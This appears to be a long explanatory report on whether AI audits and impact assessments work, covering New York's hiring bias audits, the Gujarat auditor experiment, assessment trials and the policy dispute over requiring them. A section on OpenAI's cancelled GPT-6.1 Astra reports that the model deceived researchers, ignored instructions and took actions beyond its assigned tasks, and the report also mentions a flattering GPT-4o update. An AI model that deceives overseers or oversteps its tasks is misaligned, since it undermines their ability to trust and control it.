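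| Evidence | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Did they measure harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | Nothing; they reviewed documents | Quality of data and calculations | No |
| Gujarat pollution audits | Factories with assigned auditors and factories that hired their own | Accuracy of reports, and emissions | Yes, as pollution |
| Classroom trial | The same students before and after an assessment | Which harms worried them | No |
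| Trial of harm stories | Practitioners who read vivid or ordinary stories | Time spent and kinds of harm listed | No |
| Brainstorming workshops | Teams with and without help from AI | Number and quality of ideas | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing; this was a single decision | – | No |

### New York's published bias audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all the bias audits they could find that organisations had published under New York City's hiring law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, because many reports covered several tools or jobs.

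The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains very little of its own data, and readers usually can't tell how much. Pooling matters because employers set different cut-off scores, so the same tool can exclude one group at one company and not at another. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analysis. A reader who found all four might think that four separate checks had reached the same result.

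If an auditor has too little real data, the law allows "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some audits, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so these audits can't detect bias in the tool. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Auditors did even simple calculations differently. The law requires auditors to compare each group with the most successful one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Some auditors had used a different comparison group, which can make a disparity look smaller. For example, if the most successful group has a selection rate of 50% and another has 36%, the ratio is 0.72. If the auditor instead compares the 36% with a third group's 45%, the ratio is 0.80 and the tool appears to pass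 the four-fifths rule.

Employers published some unfavourable results. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. But vendors sometimes described weak evidence as proof of fairness. One vendor's audit used only test data, and its dashboard showed every result in green.

Gerchick and colleagues also found annual repeat audits from 2024 for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the repeats appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier audits. An audit that reuses old data can't show whether the tool or the applicants have changed since the data was collected.

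### How missing data can hide a disparity

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. Auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratio, which can hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

Suppose 1,000 men and 200 women state their sex, and another 100 applicants don't. The tool selects 500 of the men (50%) and 90 of the women (45%), so the published ratio is 0.90. The true ratio depends on who the other 100 were:

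| The 100 other applicants | Women selected | Women's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 90 of 200 | 45% | 0.90 |
| 26 rejected women, and 74 men of whom half were selected | 90 of 226 | 39.8% | 0.796 |
| 100 rejected women | 90 of 300 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 100 selected women | 190 of 300 | 63% | 1.27 |

The ratio falls below 0.8 if as few as 26 of the 100 are rejected women. In general, if the tool selected *s* of *n* known women and the sex of *x* applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

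Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure estimates how many tools break the rule, because counting the unidentified applicants could also raise a ratio.

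Auditors could often narrow the range by using the tool's records, which show whether it selected each person, including those who didn't state their sex. In the example, if the auditor reported that the tool had selected 50 of the 100, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish such figures.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results. The team examined documents and did not test the tools, so the study is good evidence that many audits can't rule out discrimination, but not that the tools discriminate.

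### The Gujarat experiment

Better data won't help much if auditors have a reason to report what their clients want. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. Under the rules, auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

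With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
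- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat readings found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms volunteering.

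About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants had a large influence on the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

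The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the plants that had been furthest above those limits. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly above.

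Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these estimates "far from definitive".

Independent auditors made the submitted reports more accurate, but the new system did not lead more plants to submit them. In each year, about three in ten plants failed to submit an audit, with no significant difference between the two groups.

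### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest as auditing in Gujarat, because the audited party usually chooses and pays the auditor under the rules in New York City, Illinois and the EU. The EU's limit on how long an auditor can serve one company also resembles Gujarat's. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to doubt that certification and rotation are enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

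The repeat readings are harder to copy in AI assessments. Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against legal limits, and somebody else could repeat the measurement within days using the same method. An impact ratio is nearly as easy to check, since a second auditor can recalculate it from the same records. But there is no single correct measure of how severely a hiring tool harms people with a speech disorder. Two honest assessors can disagree about it, and a bonus for accuracy could reward whoever guessed the checker's opinion.

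Changing who pays the auditor wouldn't supply missing information either. If applicants haven't stated their race, a publicly funded auditor still doesn't know it. The auditor may also need weeks to understand a complex system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning about a client is expensive.

Enforcement also matters. Factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator known to cut off electricity, whereas New York City's hiring law imposes no direct penalty for an honest report of a bad result. The city could still test part of the Gujarat approach by randomly assigning auditors to half the employers that need one and comparing the two groups' reports. To find out whether applicants benefited, it would also have to track hiring decisions in both groups.

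### Trials of assessment methods

Honest assessors can still fail to think of a harm, so some researchers have tested the forms and methods meant to help them. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students complete impact assessments in teams during an 80-minute online class. Each team used a form from the Canadian government, the US government's council of chief information officers or Microsoft. They assessed an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants.

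Afterwards, half the students had changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Some raised effects that nobody had listed before, such as job losses among people who would never use the product.

The questions on the form influenced what students noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody who used another form did. Several students who used the American government form began to worry about children, and it was the only form with a question about them. Assessors may therefore overlook harms that the form doesn't mention.

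Students who used the Canadian form struggled to understand its scores. One wanted to go back and see which answers would have produced a lower score. A government department would have a stronger reason to try this, because a lower score can remove some of its duties.

Johnson and Heidari had no comparison group and ran no significance tests. Eighty minutes of discussion without the form might have changed the students' views just as much. The students also had only a short description of an imaginary product, so they couldn't investigate or change it.

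Testing practitioners on their own projects is more realistic. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first observed a technology organisation whose staff largely ignored its assessment templates. One team filled them in after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. The researchers wondered whether vivid stories would make practitioners take the task more seriously. In one story, a disabled employee is trapped in a lift because maintenance software has delayed repairs to lifts that few people use.

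The researchers recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in AI ethics. Each completed part of an assessment without help, then another part after reading AI-written stories about possible harms from their own project. The researchers randomly assigned each practitioner either ordinary or vivid stories.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
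| Time on the first part, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second part, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm added in the second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

This is good evidence that vivid stories hold people's attention and broaden what they consider. But a longer list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. The stories were invented and sometimes overdramatic, and the researchers did not test whether the harms people listed were likely to happen.

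Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Of the nine who replied, all six who had read vivid stories described changes, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection. The other three reported no concrete changes to a project. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers.

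AI can also help people to assess AI. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with an AI assistant and some without. Teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about the benefits, risks and remedies of a companion chatbot, and their ideas scored higher on six of eight measures of quality. The assistant improved quality very little when teams assessed a system for allocating donated kidneys.

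That result is a concern for high-risk systems, which often need specialist knowledge. The AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about long-term effects on society. One participant said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Teams with the assistant also felt less anxious about the chatbot, perhaps because they had found good remedies, or perhaps only because seeing a full page of remedies reassured them.

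Communicating the results is another problem. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a card that presents the risks and benefits of an AI use and found that it helped both ordinary readers and people familiar with impact assessments. Readers who understand an assessment can object to a project, but only if the organisation shows them the assessment in time.

### Pilots in real organisations

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment in 2022 for companies and researchers seeking access to a planned collection of National Health Service (NHS) medical images. Applicants would assess their own project, discuss it with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A committee would then consider it when deciding whether to grant access. The committee would have influence over applicants because it controlled data they needed. The government announced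 that the NHS would trial the process. A trial would have to compare projects that went through the process with similar ones that didn't to show that it protected patients.

Pilots usually test only whether organisations can complete an assessment. Johnson and Heidari cite one in which the OpenLoop programme designed an assessment with ten European AI companies. In the Netherlands, 15 public bodies tried an assessment of how algorithms affect fundamental rights, and Utrecht University, which had helped to develop the method, reported the results in 2024. Such pilots can reveal confusing questions or missing expertise, and the discussions may lead officials to change a project. But without comparable projects that had no assessment, nobody can tell which changes would have happened anyway.

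### OpenAI's cancelled release

In September 2026, internal tests did change a major decision. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model could do more complex work with less human help than earlier ones.

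Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that in tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. An agent with those faults could seriously damage a customer's files or accounts, so cancelling the model may well have prevented harm. Nobody can measure how much, because the public never used it.

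The case is strong evidence that a self-assessment can stop a release, even one planned for the following month, but much weaker evidence that self-assessments usually do. OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so here OpenAI's commercial interest and its users' safety both favored stopping the release. Commercial interest and safety might conflict if tests found, for example, that a profitable hiring tool rejected too many older applicants.

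### Environmental and data protection assessments

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record, and its effect on decisions has disappointed many researchers. Stephen Jay and colleagues concluded in a 2007 review that it had a relatively weak influence on planning decisions. Duflo and colleagues write that India's national assessment system had failed because of the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's audits. They quote a former environment minister's complaint that whoever proposes a project also prepares the report on it.

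Counting rejected projects can understate the effect of requiring assessments. A developer who knows that an assessment is coming may move a road away from a wetland before submitting plans. The assessors would then find little wrong and change nothing, even though the requirement had protected the wetland. To detect this effect, researchers would need to see early drafts of the plans or compare the project with similar ones that didn't require an assessment.

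Early drafts would also help in studying data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), but organisations don't have to publish even the final version. A regulator could ask a random sample of organisations for their first project plan, the DPIA and details of any system they launched. It could then count how often they had dropped a type of data, shortened how long they kept it or abandoned the project. The regulator would still have to examine complaints, errors and data leaks to find out whether these design changes left people better off.

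## Why assessments are missing, and the dispute over requiring them

Some assessments are missing because nobody was required to make them. This was probably true of some of the New York employers that had posted no bias audit. Researchers, auditors and campaigners have proposed six causes for the lack of independent assessments of systems that can seriously affect people. Each cause would leave a different pattern in the evidence.

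| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on people who aren't the customer | Companies test mainly for faults that buyers notice | Good |
| A bad result becomes legal evidence | Companies keep audits private, or avoid them if they expect bad results | Good for secrecy, weaker for absence |
| Assessors depend on those they assess | Reports are too favourable | Good for leniency, weak for absence |
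| Outsiders lack access | Insiders test far more than outsiders do | Partial |
| Agreed measures are lacking | Gaps are largest where measurement is hardest | Partial |
| Nobody with power demands or funds the work | Assessments appear when someone requires them and pays | Good, but much of the evidence comes from a company that sells audits |

### Harm to others and fear of lawsuits

An employer loses little when its hiring tool wrongly rejects someone. Suppose an independent assessment costs $50,000 and leads to a repair that saves applicants $200,000 in lost wages but saves the employer only $10,000. The assessment is worth far more than it costs, but the employer would lose $40,000 by commissioning it. Economists call a harm to people outside the transaction an externality.

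Companies mostly test for what their customers care about. More developers of AI agents publish capability scores than safety evaluations. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults customers would soon have noticed, fits this pattern. The explanation applies less obviously to public bodies, which have no sales to protect. But a government can also save money at claimants' expense, as Australia's did with Robodebt.

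Fear of lawsuits is another reason for companies to avoid assessments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American federal agency, collected comments on AI accountability from companies, unions and campaigners. Its *Liability rules and standards* notes that accountability records can make it easier to sue, but can also help a defendant show that it followed a defensible process. A company's incentive to carry out an assessment therefore depends on the result it expects.

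Suppose a company estimates its chance of losing a discrimination case at 10% with no audit, 5% with a good audit result, and 60% if it ignores a bad one. If it thinks a bad result is 30% likely, commissioning an audit and ignoring any bad result raises its chance of losing to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%. The audit reduces its risk only if the probability of a bad result is below about 9%. The calculation changes if the company can repair the fault cheaply, so this disincentive matters most for tools that are hard to fix.

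Some New York employers paid for audits and kept them private, which offers some support for the legal-risk explanation. But many others published unfavourable results. Legal risk also can't explain why Dutch public bodies often didn't know whether they had assessed a system.

### Dependence, access and measurement

An assessor can depend on a company even without being paid by it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. He objects that the employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks the rules can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back to test the next model.

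Auditors' lack of independence explains lenient reports much better than missing ones. In the Gujarat experiment, making auditors more independent made their reports more accurate but did not increase the number of factories that submitted reports.

Lack of access stops outsiders who would assess a system without the company's invitation. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* reports that some companies have used civil suits and anti-hacking laws to stop auditors from gathering data. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that developers cite their own attempts to provoke bad behaviour as proof of safety, but don't release tests that others could repeat. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing.

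A case from Argentina suggests how much access matters. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta, using its published methodology to reconstruct it. The researchers found contaminated training data and bias in the database, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The audit was possible only because the method was public. Lack of access doesn't explain why hospitals and ministries, which control their own records, fail to test their own systems.

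A shortage of agreed measures could affect both insiders and outsiders. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It also says that developers can't easily foresee how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the assurance market, in which firms sell checks on AI, as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

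Researchers are still designing basic assessment tools. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype consisting of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for those people, a rubric and a report template. The rubric rates both how carefully a team worked and how good the resulting system is, so an assessor would notice if a careful team had built a harmful system.

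Hospitals provide some evidence that assessments are missing partly because bias is hard to measure, since more of them had checked most of their models for accuracy than for bias. But researchers found very few audits under New York's law, even though it supplies an exact formula. Developers' reporting on bias also fell between 2022 and 2025, although the available tests were presumably not getting worse.

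### Demand for assessments and money to pay for them

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation Eticas sells audits, argue that poorer countries lack assessments more because of a lack of funding than a lack of skills. They say auditors appear once somebody with power over a system requires an assessment and pays for it. Britain has a large market for AI assurance, and a 2024 government study found 524 firms selling such goods or services there, although only 84 specialised in it. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, of which less than 0.5 per cent, or under about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

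Some of the best-documented assessments in poorer countries, including the audit of Robot Laura, had a sponsor. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that no major funder of consequential AI in these countries requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They also find that the new national AI safety institutes mostly study advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

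An audit may not be made public even when someone has paid for it. Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for matching more than 25,000 registered job seekers with vacancies, but neither that report nor its audit of the child-welfare score has been published.

A shortage of skilled assessors may matter more than Eticas suggests. Independent American hospitals test their models less than hospitals in groups do, probably because they have less money and fewer specialists. Those two shortages are hard to separate, since a hospital with more money could hire specialists. But a sudden legal duty to assess AI systems could still create more work than competent assessors can do. In one survey that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, only 37% of people who said they worked in algorithm auditing had ever taken part in an audit.

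The evidence suggests that AI systems go unassessed mainly because demand for assessments is weak and the harm falls on people other than the customer. These causes reinforce each other, because the people with the most to gain from an assessment seldom have the power to order one. Assessors' dependence on the organisations they assess better explains why existing assessments are lenient, and fear of legal consequences why organisations keep them private. Most of this evidence comes from surveys, interviews and individual cases, which can't show how much removing only one cause would increase the number of assessments.

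### Requiring independent assessment

Many campaigners and researchers conclude that the law should create the missing demand for independent assessments. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", and argued that outsiders bring more independence, breadth and depth.

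The privacy group EPIC and two allied organisations have argued that companies should have to prove their systems are safe, rather than the public having to prove harm. NTIA's *Proof of claims and trustworthiness* cites their submission in its discussion of the burden of proof. When Colorado repealed its assessment duty, EPIC objected that the state had removed "important safety and testing requirements".

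Deborah Raji, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, designed a scheme for the United States with three parts, which Stanford HAI describes:

- A national incident reporting system would show which systems to audit first.
- An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits.
- Certified auditors would get the data they need through a regulator, whether or not the company wanted to cooperate.

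If hundreds of rejected applicants complained about the same hiring tool, for example, the board could make it a priority and the regulator could obtain the scores. The scheme would help with access and standards, and the board could monitor auditors who were too close to their clients. The scheme would find fewer problems in systems whose effects people don't notice, because people would file few reports about them.

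Others have asked for narrower duties. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* records that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wanted mandatory audits, and that Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, proposed that companies either disclose an outside assessment or state that nobody has done any accountability work. This rule would cost an unassessed company almost nothing, but it would let the public tell a missing assessment from an unpublished one.

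CDT supports outside assessment only with safeguards, and its researchers set out eight conditions they consider necessary for it to be effective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a duty too narrow to change much of what employers do. An assessment scheme would therefore have to start from the ways a system can hurt people, not only from what auditors can easily measure.

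CDT (2025) argues that assessments don't all need the same scope. In its view, testing a system against a defined standard can lead directly to action, such as keeping a product off the market, while a broader investigation of a particular harm can show that the established tests are insufficient. For example, a regulator could use the impact ratio to decide whether an employer may keep using a tool, and also pay for interviews with disabled applicants, whom the ratio doesn't cover.

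The best argument against requiring assessments is that a bad requirement can be worse than none, because it can certify a harmful product. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal by the non-profit Fathom to give some legal immunity to companies that passed voluntary outside checks. The California law that grew out of the proposal treats an audit only as evidence. With full immunity, an applicant wrongly rejected by a certified tool could lose a case because of an audit that didn't cover people like them.

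A law can also reward developers for promising little. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, a forum post about New York's law on advanced models, points out that this happens when a developer is judged against its own safety framework. An outside auditor wouldn't fix this if they only checked whether the developer had kept its promises.

Supporters can answer part of this objection by changing who selects the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation and independent funding, because AI safety claims now rest on tests by companies or by vendors they select. The journalist Khari Johnson reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that Governor Newsom asked experts to advise on placing evaluators inside the companies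 that develop the most powerful systems. Neither idea would settle what an evaluator should measure. No study has shown that requiring AI assessments reduces harm, so supporters rely heavily on analogies with pollution audits and drug trials.

### Leaving assessment to companies under common standards

BSA, the software industry group, opposed both of California's new auditor laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group said the laws would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, and could add to fragmentation. If three states define "selected" differently, for example, the vendor of one hiring tool has to pay for three calculations, and customers may see three different results for the same software.

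LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out a related argument for private checks over government ones: private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and competition pushes them to keep their standards current. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to have licensed verifiers audit how they manage risk. This goes further than self-assessment, but the developers would still hire the verifiers themselves.

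The software industry is divided. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both Californian laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. A large developer may prefer one strict national rule to many state rules, and can afford compliance more easily than a small rival.

BSA's argument is much stronger as a case for making the states' methods compatible than as a case against outside assessors. Common standards improve the method but don't change employers' incentives, so an employer could follow ISO/IEC 42005 faithfully and still decide that a harm to applicants was acceptable. Competition pushes verifiers to give their customers what they want, as it did with rating agencies before 2008. Waiting for standards also leaves people living with unassessed systems, as has happened in the EU.

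### Regulating the decision instead of the system

Colorado's legislators replaced the assessment requirement with rights for the people affected. Lieberman (2026), in *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, reports that many critics had found the old duties unworkable. A working group convened by Governor Polis agreed unanimously on the replacement, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

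The reasoning is that harm is hard to predict. An assessor has to guess whom a tool might treat unfairly, while a rejected applicant knows the outcome and may know which fact is wrong. An applicant who gets notice, an explanation and a human review can challenge the outcome, whether the mistake came from the software, the data or the recruiter. This approach also spares companies that never harm anyone from having to write a long assessment.

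Existing discrimination law is meant to give vendors a reason to test their products, even without a duty to do so, because they can expect to pay a share of any damages. Lieberman explains that a court will divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If a job applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory use of the tool to the other.

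The division also creates a risk for the applicant. Under joint and several liability, an applicant can collect the whole sum from either company. Colorado's new law rules that out in these cases, so if the vendor goes bankrupt, the applicant may recover only the employer's $30,000. The law also makes the developer liable only for uses that it intended, documented or agreed to in a contract.

The strongest practical objection concerns evidence. Ana Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the technical records needed to reconstruct it. They write about EU law, but an employer in Denver that rents its hiring software has the same problem. It can report that an applicant scored 41 out of 100 without knowing why. A trade association of information managers told NTIA that an organisation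 that can't explain such a decision should be liable for it. Liability would encourage employers to demand better records, but it wouldn't create records for applicants who have already been rejected.

Individual rights also depend on people using them. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 2% of them ask for a review, and every review succeeds. The employer corrects 20 decisions and has no obligation to look for the other 980. In Colorado, people can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so an applicant who wants to sue must first suspect discrimination and then bring a discrimination case.

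Colorado's attorney general could narrow or widen these rights through rulemaking, which formally opened in August, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Lieberman expects the rules to define what it means for a tool to "materially influence" a decision.

### What compliance costs

Arguments about burden often come without figures. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of meeting the Act's requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000:

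| Cost to the developer | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 | €7,000 |
| Verification | €3,000 | €7,500 |
| **Total** | **€9,000** | **€14,500** |
| **Share of the system's value** | **5%** | **9%** |

The Commission put the deployer's cost of human oversight at another €5,000 to €8,000 a year, where the use calls for it.

These totals leave out the cost of a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires developers to have. In a study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a developer with 20 high-risk products, the initial cost would be roughly €10,000 to €16,500 per product. A start-up with a single product worth €170,000 would spend more on the procedures than the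 product is worth. Large medical device companies already have such systems and would mostly have to adapt them.

The estimates are forecasts made before the technical standards existed, and the Act has changed since. They mostly cover self-assessment, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a fully independent assessment. They are also of little use for Colorado, whose repealed law had no conformity checks of this kind. Even so, they make one of the critics' claims more precise. The expense is modest for an established company with many products but can be prohibitive for a small one. This is an argument for shared assessments, public funding or lighter duties for small firms. Whether an assessment is worth the expense depends on how much harm it prevents.

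### Doubting the instrument

Some critics think all three approaches expect too much of documents and procedures. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst examined what happens when a company must carry out an assessment that gives it discretion. Staff turn the duty into templates, training and approvals that fit the company's existing routines. Lawyers try to limit liability, and engineers concentrate on what they can measure. People inside and outside the company eventually accept the routine as compliance, even if it no longer serves the law's purpose.

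Staff at one technology organisation filled in an assessment after finishing the work, only to satisfy clients. An outside assessor could also make assessment a formality by selling a standard report that its own clients find easy to pass.

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues ask who decides what counts as an impact. They argue that people construct impacts as measurable stand-ins for harm. New York's law, for instance, measures discrimination as a ratio of selection rates. By that measure, a woman who is humiliated by a webcam interview but gets the job has suffered no impact. If the vendor, the auditor and the regulator choose the measures among themselves, the assessment may leave out the main complaint of the people who live with the system. Consulting those people helps only if it can change what is measured as well as the findings.

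The most radical objection is that an audit can make an unacceptable system look legitimate. Suppose an auditor finds that a face recognition network identifies all ethnic groups equally well. That does nothing for someone who objects to police tracking everyone in public, and the police can now call the system fair. These critics want such uses banned. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, that too many American state leaders plan how to use AI without first deciding whether to use it at all.

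Selbst still favours impact assessments, because even an imperfect one leaves a record of what a company knew and why it made its choices. Regulators and researchers can use such records to write better rules later. The benefit is smaller when the records stay secret, as most do.

Assessments can also supply the evidence for stopping a system, as the court-appointed experts' findings on face recognition in Buenos Aires did. A good assessment includes the option of not using the system, as HUDERIA's does, though that option has little effect if nobody can enforce it. Bans can't replace assessment for tools that most people want in some form, such as sepsis alerts, because critics of assessment still need a way to find out which versions work.

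### Disagreements about facts and about values

These camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Raji and Selbst wrote a paper together, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which criticises policymakers for assuming that AI products work. CDT wants outside assessment but shares some of the sceptics' fears about it. Much of what remains in dispute is factual:

- whether an outside assessor prevents more harm than a careful developer does alone;
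- whether the prospect of lawsuits makes companies test their products, or makes them avoid keeping records;
- how many wrongly treated people would ask for an explanation or review;
- whether passing an audit leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected.

Better data could change minds on all of these. For example, the case for mandatory assessment would be weaker if liability alone led Colorado's employers to test their tools thoroughly, and stronger if few applicants used their new rights and a later audit found large disparities.

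Even with perfect data, people would still disagree about how far a benefit to many can justify serious harm to a few. Suppose everyone accepts that a fraud detector lets a ministry pay 10,000 honest claimants a week earlier but wrongly cuts off 50 others for two months. Some people would keep it and compensate the 50. Others would say that a government may not impose such a harm on anyone without first showing that it has no better alternative.

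They may also differ over what to do while the numbers are unknown. EPIC would make the company wait until it has evidence of safety, which could delay useful tools. Colorado lets the company proceed and gives people remedies afterwards, so some people have to be harmed first. Neither approach addresses the objection of someone who wants police face recognition banned on principle.
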